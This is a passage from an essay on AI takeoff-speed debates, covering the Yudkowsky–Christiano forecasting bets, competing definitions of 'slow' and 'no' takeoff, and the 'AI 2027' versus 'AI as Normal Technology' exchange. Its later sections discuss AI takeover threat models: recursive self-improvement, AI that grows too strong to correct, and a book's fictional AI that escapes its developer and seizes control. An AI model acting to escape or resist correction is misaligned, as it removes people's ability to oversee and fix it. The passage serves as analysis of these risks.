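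Yudkowsky made a similar point in the September discussion, saying that anyone who wanted nuclear weapons to look like business as usual could surely find a graph for it, perhaps by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending instead of destruction per bomb. Christiano thought cost was the right measure. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he estimated that the bomb became significantly more cost-effective than conventional weapons only after a few more years and a few tens of billions more. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that accounted for about 35 percent of world munitions spending.

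Christiano still considered the bomb more abrupt than almost any other technology, though not nearly as abrupt as what Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky said that he expected AI to be different, and that he wouldn't be so much more worried about it if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons. Even a complete survey of past jumps would therefore be evidence about AI only if AI resembles the cases in the survey.

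### Current events

They also tried to use current news as evidence. Yudkowsky had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks before they shook the markets. If professional investors react that late to public information, he asked, why expect them to spot AI's profits early and smooth its arrival? Christiano looked up the figures and found that the market had fallen 1.5 percent since Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. "Draw whatever lesson you want from that," he wrote. Yudkowsky replied that a 2 percent fall was close to noise and that he had meant the wilder swings closer to Evergrande.

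A better test came in November, when Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021) discussed a new program called EfficientZero. It had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" in the part of AI most relevant to AGI.

If both programs had played equally well, the gain would have been 2,000-fold, but MuZero played better and wasn't designed to learn from so few frames. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a more frame-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play as well. Christiano guessed that progress on this task had been roughly fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the third, which didn't strike him as strange. He also worked out that simply combining two published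 methods would have beaten the old record, a sign that few people had been trying.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was puzzled that the argument continued after the estimate fell to fourfold, and asked whether a jump of that size would ever have been a problem for Christiano. Yudkowsky said no, because a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress in software. He had first taken the gain to be between tenfold and a hundredfold, and said he should have made it clearer that the lower estimate was much less of a problem for Christiano. He later gave Christiano "a Bayes point", a little credit for having given a higher probability to what happened. Both agreed that the update was small and that the true size of the gain remained uncertain.

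Christiano thought he should get a point every time something boring happened. Suppose he gives a certain kind of surprise a 5 percent chance and Yudkowsky gives it 20 percent. Each time the surprise fails to happen, the odds that Christiano is the better forecaster rise by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. After four boring results, they have roughly doubled. A single surprise, however, multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favor by four. So people who notice only surprises will nearly always think the evidence favors Yudkowsky, unless somebody also records the times when nothing surprising happened.

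### The Olympiad bet

That same month they found that they gave different odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days, each worth up to 7 points. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI could do it in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of this at about 1 percent, then at 2 percent, and gave less than 4 percent for the end of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8 percent for 2025, which Yudkowsky doubled to "at least 16%".

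Christiano then reviewed recent contests and found that he had underestimated how often a student could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He raised his probability that an AI could win gold to 8 percent, compared with Yudkowsky's 16 percent. He published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold within the contest's time limits. They were betting their reputations as forecasters.

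Even this bet had an inconsistent deadline. Both men had at some point talked about "the end of 2025", but the final terms required an AI from before that summer's contest. The prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on Manifold, avoided some of this ambiguity by paying out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano explained there that he gave his 4 percent estimate before looking at any problems, and that the bet used the 8 percent.

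In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. The year before, Google had scored 28 points with more specialized systems that took longer than the contest allows. This time both companies used language models that worked in ordinary prose, and OpenAI said it had not built its model specially for the Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

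Christiano had separately forecast a less than 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with exceptions for some combinations of subjects. In 2024 Google's system solved problem 6, which only a handful of students managed. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 was the hardest under Christiano's rule, and Google's system failed it. In 2025 the hardest problem under his rule was problem 6, and both systems failed it. Christiano therefore lost the bet on gold but was right about the hardest problem, partly because of how he had defined it.

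A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that Manifold's market had paid out and that Christiano had confirmed the result. Another reader wrote that by then they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### What one win is worth

Yudkowsky won because he had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds that he is the better forecaster on this question. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted in Christiano's favor by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84), because both had expected that outcome.

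Other people also made forecasts. Soon after Manifold's market opened, somebody bet its price down from 58 to 40 percent and called it "a steal". Another reader of the post gave 30 percent. The table scores each forecaster by dividing the probability they gave to what happened by the probability Christiano gave.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Credit relative to Christiano after a gold | Credit if there had been no gold |
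|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 | 0.91 |
| A reader of the post | 30% | 3.75 | 0.76 |
| Manifold, after the price fell | 40% | 5 | 0.65 |

The market's forecast was better than Yudkowsky's, but nobody knows what its traders thought about takeoff. One reader who took Yudkowsky's side added that the traders' reasons probably differed from his, and that most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16 percent. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky had the more unusual opinion.

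The result of this bet is evidence about takeoff only to the extent that different views of takeoff implied different forecasts about the Olympiad. Suppose someone gives a hard takeoff a 50 percent chance. If believers in a hard takeoff had all given AI a 16 percent chance of winning gold, and everyone else had given it 8 percent, the gold medals should raise that person's probability of a hard takeoff to 67 percent. If the two groups had averaged 12 and 11 percent, it should rise only to 52 percent.

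Christiano thought the bet had only a weak connection to the takeoff dispute. He called it mostly a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had no real trend to extrapolate, so his success or failure would give little evidence about extrapolating trends. The field had attracted little money, so the bet didn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, and it wasn't economically important enough to test his claim about early investment. He and Yudkowsky were also hopeful about similar methods. He would have preferred a question that bore on these issues, but they hadn't found one.

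Yet in the same post he wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on who makes a serious effort, and how good their engineering is, than on gradually scaling up models. If so, somebody could make a sudden effort in a neglected area, as DeepMind did with Go.

The events of 2025 fit that reason only partly. OpenAI's result came from a small team with an idea that, according to one of its researchers, few had believed in. But the team worked inside one of the world's best-funded laboratories and used general techniques that the company expected to improve its other models.

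Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result wasn't much of a jump. In May, two months before the contest, Google had announced that its Deep Think system could solve a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad, and older models had come close. By this account, anyone who had followed AI's progress in mathematics through the spring would have learned little from the gold medals. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the result a big deal because the methods behind it were general, and notes that prediction markets had implied gold was unlikely that year. They could both be right, because going from 28 points to 35 in a year is fairly gradual progress, but it still reached gold sooner than Christiano, Metaculus forecasters and even Yudkowsky had thought probable.

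Luck in the choice of problems also affects the result. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that in 2015 a program designed for a few standard types of problem might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest one. Yudkowsky needed only one of the bet's four contests to suit machines, which was one of Christiano's reasons for doubling his estimate. The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point after the 2025 contest. He said that students who might not reliably win bronze could win gold if they had more time, worked as a team or submitted only their best attempts, so a score means little unless we know the conditions under which it was achieved.

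### The bets they didn't make

Yudkowsky stressed that the Olympiad came up only after he had named several events he thought more likely if Christiano was right than if he was. These included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't recognize most of this as his view. He never expected many programmers to earn that much, and he thought $10 trillion training runs would come only after people had faced the danger from AI.

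Christiano did offer a bet on growth. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* he put a 25 percent chance on four consecutive years before 2045 in which real output grows by more than 10 percent a year, clearly because of automation. His definition of slow takeoff requires much faster growth. Output must double in four years, which takes about 19 percent a year, whereas four years of 10 percent growth raise it by 46 percent. Christiano acknowledged that the bet was also a bad one for Yudkowsky, who could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

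Yudkowsky and Christiano had already discussed several other predictions that September. Five years later, many of them are possible to check.

World output has not yet had the year of 10 percent growth that Christiano expected to see before any AI catastrophe. Since 2022 it has grown by between 3 and 4 percent a year. It grew by about 6 percent in 2021, but only after shrinking by about 3 percent during the pandemic, and Yudkowsky had wanted to exclude that sort of rebound. Even in the United States, where much of the AI industry is, growth has stayed within its historical range. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) partly attributed that pace to business investment in AI. Christiano's prediction hasn't failed, since its only deadline is an AI catastrophe, but nothing so far counts in its favor.

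**Nvidia.** Christiano's boldest forecast was about the company that makes most of the chips for AI. He thought Nvidia was selling its processors at about ten times what they cost to make, and that competitors such as Google would soon wear this markup down. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was happy to use TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, for comparison. (He had made the same bet the year before and lost, with his semiconductor shares up 50 percent and Nvidia up 70.)

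He was wrong by a wide margin. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since the chat, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia kept about 56% of its revenue as profit, so it had not lost its markup.

This failure is more informative about takeoff than the Olympiad result, because the forecast came from one of Christiano's general principles. He expects large profits to attract competitors who erode any lead, and for the same reason he doubts that one AI project could pull far ahead. Yet Nvidia held an enormous lead for five years in one of the most closely watched markets in the world. Yudkowsky had remarked at the time of the forecast that Nvidia's position seemed "pretty un-Paul-ish". But he declined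 to make a forecast of his own, and Christiano warned him, with a smile, that without one he couldn't later claim that reality had proved him right.

Christiano expected annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software, to rise quickly to some level below $10 million and then double every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025. Other products soon overtook the original Codex, so the fairest comparison is with coding tools in general, and his forecast was far too low for those. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its tool Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its general release.

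Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. If he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one. The outcome fits his view better than Christiano's, but it isn't quite the kind of jump that Christiano ruled out. Christiano said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than was spent on it. The laboratories had spent billions on their models before these tools earned billions. So revenue from a single product leapt, but the leap is much smaller relative to the money that companies had already put in.

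In November Christiano gave Tesla a one in three chance of having fully self-driving cars in 2024. It didn't, but the outcome does almost nothing to settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare with Christiano's.

Christiano's forecast of enormous spending before AI becomes decisive, which Yudkowsky's model had more or less ruled out, looks much better. Customers are now buying Nvidia's data center products, which made up about 93 percent of its latest revenue, at a rate of about $430 billion a year. That is more than four times Christiano's 2021 estimate of worldwide spending on hardware research. This is his best result, and spending also roughly doubled each year, as he expected, instead of leaping from almost nothing.

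Abilities, investment and output have moved very differently since 2021. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky was right can point out that AI won gold at the Olympiad while world growth stayed at 3 or 4 percent, as he had said it would until the end. Someone who prefers Christiano's view can point to the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on AI before any system has taken over the world. Both can accept the same figures, and neither has to explain away the other's evidence, because Yudkowsky had said that AI might arrive in the middle of a gold rush and Christiano had never predicted rapid growth by 2026.

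During the September discussion, the two men came close to agreeing on a better measure. Yudkowsky cared little about a 10 percent rise in world output in itself. But he said it would start to feel like part of a foom story if it happened because the production of computing power had started at 2.5 percent of output and quadrupled. Christiano expected making and improving hardware and software to account for 10 to 20 percent of output by the time AI takes over its own development. Nvidia's data center sales alone are now just under 0.4 percent of world output. If they kept doubling every year, they would pass the 2.5 percent in Yudkowsky's example in a little under three years.

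## Slow takeoff and no takeoff: two views that share a label

Paul Christiano and the economist Tyler Cowen have both predicted a slow takeoff. Christiano means that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one. In a blog post on why takeoff will be "relatively slow", Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent doubles in 28 years instead of 35. Cotra links to Cowen's post as an example of scepticism.

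Christiano's "slow takeoff" was a matter of years even in 2018, and his dates have moved a long way since then. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November 2026 that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Someone new to the subject will probably understand "slow takeoff" in Cowen's sense, as ordinary technological change, which badly misdescribes Christiano's view.

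### No takeoff

Cowen's view has its own name, "no takeoff", which means that AI never makes the world economy grow far faster than it does now. One suggested cut-off is growth of 30 percent in a single year. Someone can hold this view and still think superintelligent machines are possible, because the view is only that growth will stay moderate with or without them.

Christiano's definitions have no proper place for this view. He defined slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling, and fast takeoff as its negation. Taken literally, this makes Cowen a believer in fast takeoff, because at 2.5 percent growth output never doubles within four years. The definitions also count as fast every world in which growth stays below about 19 percent a year, the rate at which output doubles in four years.

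If growth rises to 25 percent and stays there, output doubles in a little over three years but never in a single year. That is a slow takeoff on the natural reading of Christiano's words, but growth stays below the 30 percent cut-off.

The obvious fix is to require that output double within a year at some point. The literal wording is unlikely to make anyone confuse Cowen's view with Yudkowsky's, but it matters for forecasts. If someone gives slow takeoff a 40 percent chance and fast takeoff the other 60, most of that 60 percent could be for explosive growth or for another fifty years of 2 percent growth.

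### Three views from the same starting point

Ajeya Cotra compares the three views in her post of 12 February 2026, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. She assumes for all three that AI will be able to do the intellectual work of science by mid-2028.

In the fast view, AI then only has to improve its own software, which makes it vastly superhuman within months.

On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but software alone can't drive this loop. AI runs on chips, and making chips takes factories, the machines inside them, the machines that build those machines, and so on back to raw materials. AI has to automate that whole chain before the loop runs at full strength. On this view, the transformation therefore takes years instead of months, and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all the thinking that scientists do.

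In the sceptical view, AI speeds up research modestly, or perhaps only maintains a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

Cotra thinks this one difference explains much of the disagreement about policy. If a six-month lead in AI brings a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can probably impose its will on everyone else, but countries have much less to gain from racing if it brings a lead of only about six months in weapons. Likewise, slowing AI down makes sense if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200.

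The last two views are easy to confuse, as her own labels show. Near the beginning of the post, she says people who aren't worried about AI believe takeoff will be "very slow". By the end, she says the same people believe there will be "no takeoff at all", and she uses "slow" for the middle view.

Fixing the starting point removes one source of confusion, since all three views are then about equally capable AI. But some sceptics would not accept the starting point. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't bring any discontinuity. In a September 2026 note, he explains that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize and still essential. He cites programming, where AI writes nearly all the code on many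 teams. Those teams ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

"AI does all the scientists' thinking" could mean that AI does every task anyone can write down, or that nobody needs the scientists. Narayanan's prediction is about the first meaning. Someone who thought nobody would need the scientists, but still expected research to go only modestly faster, would have to believe that thinking was never much of a constraint on research.

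### A thousandfold disagreement

Cotra had described the range of opinion a few months earlier, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Wiblin says they recorded it on 20 October 2025. He said that some thoughtful people expect AI to raise growth by 0.3 percentage points at its peak, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000 percent a year or more. At the low estimate, annual growth would be about 2.3 percent and output would take more than a century to reach eleven times its present size, compared with one year at the high estimate.

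Part of this comes from the word "AGI". Cotra sat on a panel at a DealBook event in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. Later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. Cotra didn't raise her hand either time, so at least six of the other nine must have held both opinions.

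When she asked some of them about this, they quickly backed off and wondered what AGI really meant. One reply was that we more or less have it already and people keep moving the goalposts. Cotra thinks this watering down also makes AGI look like no big deal, because if GPT-5 was AGI, then AGI has arrived and not much has changed.

The panellists' disagreement with Cotra about 2030 was therefore mostly verbal. Their earlier dates for "AGI" were misleading, because they expected much less to happen than she did. She thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

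That forecast doesn't depend on the word, and she traces the dispute over it to two ways of reading history. Sceptics look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew by about 2 percent a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet didn't visibly raise that rate, so many economists conclude that new technology keeps growth at 2 percent rather than raising it. People who expect an explosion look at the last 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1 percent a year, so it has multiplied about twentyfold since then. They explain this by a loop in which more people had more ideas, which let the land feed more people. AI and robots that can make more AI and robots would restart the loop without the wait for children to grow up.

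The sceptics distrust estimates of output in 3000 BC, with some reason. But both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well under 1 percent a year to about 2 percent, so neither can assume that the growth rate must stay fixed.

Each side has an explanation of why the other is wrong. Sceptics say that people have always expected the next invention to change everything, and that a neat story about robots building robots leaves out the delays nobody anticipates. The other side says that sceptics assume there must be bottlenecks, and that the ones they name might hold growth below 1,000 percent but don't explain why it should stop at 2 percent, or even at 10. The sceptics' explanation would have been right about television, but Cotra, who admits that she leans towards the faster view, thinks it makes them less interested in the details of how AI might build the robots.

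A commenter on Wiblin's forum post about the interview thought that a lot of the gap came from the words "economic growth", because things that AI makes very cheap barely count in measured output. The commenter suggested asking about energy use instead, and thought most economists would readily agree that it could rise a thousandfold if AI made nuclear fusion work, and would deny only that measured output would rise to match. This probably explains some of the distance between 2 percent and 1,000. But the economists would be agreeing only about what would happen if AI did this, and the two sides still disagree about whether AI will do things like that within a couple of decades.

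Wiblin remarked that the two camps might be aiming for a similar speed of change, and that they push in opposite directions because their forecasts differ. Cotra said that people who want to speed AI up tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35, while people who fear it think the change will take perhaps a year, and would like to stretch it to ten.

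### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 a group including Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Two weeks later Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject fast takeoff and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but only as fast as firms, laws and habits change. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each has its own speed limit.

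Readers soon treated the two works as opposite ends of a scale, and the authors replied to each other. Some of the debate that followed plainly came from misunderstanding.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted a gradual increase in automated AI research with a "singular, discontinuous moment" of self-improvement. In his reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander agreed that the increase would be gradual. He wrote that there are "no discontinuities in our model", only curves that grow very fast. Both sides predict continuous progress, so describing it as continuous does not help decide which of them is right.

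They had also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution never selected anyone for forecasting, so human brains are probably nowhere near the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that he had missed their point. By human ability they mean what people can do with training and tools, including AI tools, and they think a good team with simple software can already get almost everything out of the available data. An unaided brain may well be far from the limit even if such a team is close to it. Whether AI would beat the team remains in dispute.

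The two sides also disagreed about how far AI had already spread. Alexander cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said AI was apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Both could be right about the doctors, because they measure adoption differently. Alexander counts whether people use a technology at all, and argues that a single session could be enough to set a country's tariffs. Narayanan and Kapoor count how much people use it and for what, and they pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out.

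Other disagreements in the exchange did not depend on an ambiguous word. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-driving cars took two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand their tests only gradually. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which suggests to him that the cars' AI learned slowly and that later AI need not. He also thinks the slowest adopters hardly matter. In "AI 2027" the important users are AI companies, governments and armies, and no regulator stops an AI company from using its own latest model.

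### What they agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in November, explains why some of its authors found no strong disagreements about the near future when they looked for them at a two-day workshop that July. The result had surprised them. The co-authors included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland from the AI 2027 side, and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

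The essay, which came out in the magazine Asterisk, starts by fixing a term. "Strong AGI" means something like humans in the cloud, AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, only faster and cheaper. With that settled, both sides accepted that:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically.
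- If anybody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next ten years, things will not be normal at all.
- AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, perhaps by 2027 or 2028.
- It may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris, at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
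- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- AI companies should be open about their safety measures and accept outside audits, and governments need staff who can follow what the companies are doing.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

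The first two points did the most to narrow the disagreement. Before the definition, one side said that AI was normal and the other said that it was profoundly abnormal. Afterwards, they agreed about AI without strong AGI and about a world that gets strong AGI soon. Their main remaining disagreement is about whether and how we get from one to the other.

| Question | Authors of "AI 2027" | Authors of "AI as Normal Technology" |
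|---|---|---|
| Will strong AGI arrive within ten years? | More likely than not | They don't expect it |
| Can a company develop it in the laboratory? | Yes, especially once AI automates AI research | No, it needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What would self-improvement lead to? | A rapid intelligence explosion | Gains that run into limits outside the AI |
| Do high benchmark scores mean AI can do the job? | There is a gap, but some scores are good evidence | The gap is large, and people will beat the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
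| Can people control powerful AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help to manage it |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen gave 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, as their median dates for strong AGI. These were two to four years later than their estimates when they published "AI 2027", so for a while the two sides drew slightly closer. A year later Mowshowitz reported that the team's timelines had shortened dramatically.

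That change followed a report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, on the AI company Anthropic. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

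Both sides had agreed that AI would speed up research but "not dramatically so" before strong AGI. They never said whether a doubling counts as dramatic, so people can interpret the figure either as an early sign of the explosion or as the ordinary effect of a useful tool.

Despite their opposing views, both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writes that this seems to show AI making discoveries by itself. One could object that mathematics isn't quite "science" because it needs no experiments, but the proof still suggests that both camps were too cautious.

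### Altman's slow, fast and gentle

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the vocabulary of takeoff more publicly than almost anyone, and in several senses.

| Date | What Altman said | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination | How long takeoff lasts, and how smooth it is |
| Early 2025 | A fast takeoff is "more plausible than I thought" | Clock time |
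| June 2025 | "The takeoff has started" | The rise in AI's abilities |
| June 2025 | The singularity will be gentle, "one smooth curve" | Continuous takeoff |

He made the second remark in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* took him to mean rapid self-improvement and saw a shift from his earlier, more measured stance. The last two rows come from the essay he published a few months later. To someone who thinks "gentle" means slow, he seems to have changed his mind twice in half a year.

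In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggests that AI may let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. The first would be a tenfold speedup and the second a 120-fold speedup. Most people would call the second a fast takeoff, though it could still follow a smooth curve. Altman also calls today's AI-assisted research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. But his claim that "the takeoff has started" can't refer to world output, which was growing no faster than usual.

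A "singularity" doesn't have to be sudden either. Fortune (2026) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularize the word, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. A takeoff of about sixteen years is slow by the standards of this debate.

"Gentle" is a troublesome label because it also describes how the change will feel. Altman predicts that living through it will be "impressive but manageable", and that people will go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* took the title to suggest something "big but manageable and even mundane". *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman did list solving alignment as the first thing to do. But smooth progress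 is no reason to expect the change to be manageable, and Altman's main support for that prediction is that people have always adapted before.

On 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, so that people stay in control. Landymore reports that he wanted the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. His proposal fits none of the definitions neatly because it focuses on the gap between AI and people, which can widen whether progress is smooth or jagged.

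### How much of the gap is verbal?

Most of the apparent dispute between sceptics and believers about the next few years was verbal. It went away when they said what they meant by "AGI", "gradual" and "normal". The workshop is unusually good evidence of this because its participants were trying to disagree.

The longer-term dispute also remains when we avoid the words "takeoff", "slow", "AGI" and "normal". We can ask instead whether world output will grow by 30 percent in any year before 2050. Cowen's forecast implies that it won't. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to transform the world far more than that within a decade. Doubts about how to measure output make borderline cases unclear, but 2.5 percent growth is easy to distinguish from 30 percent.

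Some people fall between the camps, and their views show the disagreement that remains once the verbal confusion is cleared up. *We Must Act Now*, an open letter from 2026, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a vastly shorter time. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* found the first claim too timid, if anything, but objected to the second. Its writer and the signatories expect a transformation of similar size and have a real disagreement about how long it will take.

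Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is much middle ground between the two positions. They think the positions rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so mixing them risks contradiction, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. They also decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, because they consider such scenarios meaningful only within the other side's way of thinking. That may be reasonable, but it makes their view harder to test than one with dated predictions.

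Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as the crux and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They replied that it isn't a crux for them because the obstacles that matter lie outside the AI, in regulation, real-world data and organizational habits. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes it at least a partial crux for both sides.

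## Whether warnings of catastrophe assume a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky predicts both a fast takeoff and the death of everyone on Earth, and critics often say that the second prediction depends on the first. If they are right, every year of gradual progress is a reason to worry less about extinction. Yudkowsky has denied that link since well before the argument reached a wider public.

In their September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky described to Christiano one way the economy might double over four years before anybody builds AGI. A group uses an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles, which would make this a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, and then somebody builds the AGI that ends the world. "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES," Yudkowsky wrote. He said much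 the same about a scenario in which a company makes a lot of money from a superhuman translator for six months before the world ends.

Christiano also thought that the danger had little to do with speed. A week later, in Christiano and colleagues' follow-up discussion, Yudkowsky asked him whether he worried more about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said he did, partly because wiping out all life with a pathogen would take deliberate and fairly competent malice, whereas people could lose control of the future just by creating AI competitors with different goals. He thought that avoiding this would take deliberate effort.

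Yudkowsky said that much of the threat came from AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Christiano replied that the danger was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though he added that a fast takeoff makes it more useful to prepare in advance. Yudkowsky's phrase combines speed with becoming too strong to adjust, which an AI could do in an afternoon or over thirty years.

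In arguments about catastrophe, "fast takeoff" can stand for at least three premises, and any of them could be true without the other two.

| Premise | A future in which only this premise is true |
|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | AI takes over AI research and doubles its own abilities every month, as past trends had led forecasters to expect. People can still retrain any system that misbehaves. |
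| Progress breaks from past trends | Human researchers discover a method that brings ten years of ordinary progress at once. The new AI can't improve itself, and people can still correct it. |
| Errors become impossible to correct | Human researchers make AI 5 percent better every year. After several decades, the systems that run armies and power grids can defeat any attempt to change them. |

### The book and its critics

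Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose what it ends up wanting. They also argue that power would help a superintelligence achieve almost any goal, and that people would have only one chance to get its goals right. Three chapters describe a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes from a company called Galvanic and takes over the world.

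In *More Was Possible* (2025), a book review for Asterisk, Clara Collier called fast takeoff central to the book's argument that building AGI would almost inevitably cause extinction, and complained that the book barely introduces the idea, let alone defends it. She thinks the claim that humanity gets only "one shot" assumes that today's AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, she thinks we will get more than one shot.

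So Collier's objection to "fast takeoff" is about a break from past trends. Someone could accept it and still expect a takeoff that is fast in calendar time, with AI going from human level to superintelligence within a year along a smooth curve.

In an earlier version of the review, Collier targeted a different premise of the book, an intelligence explosion, which she called "load-bearing for everything that follows". Yudkowsky responded that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. Collier reported his response in the revised review and said she disagreed.

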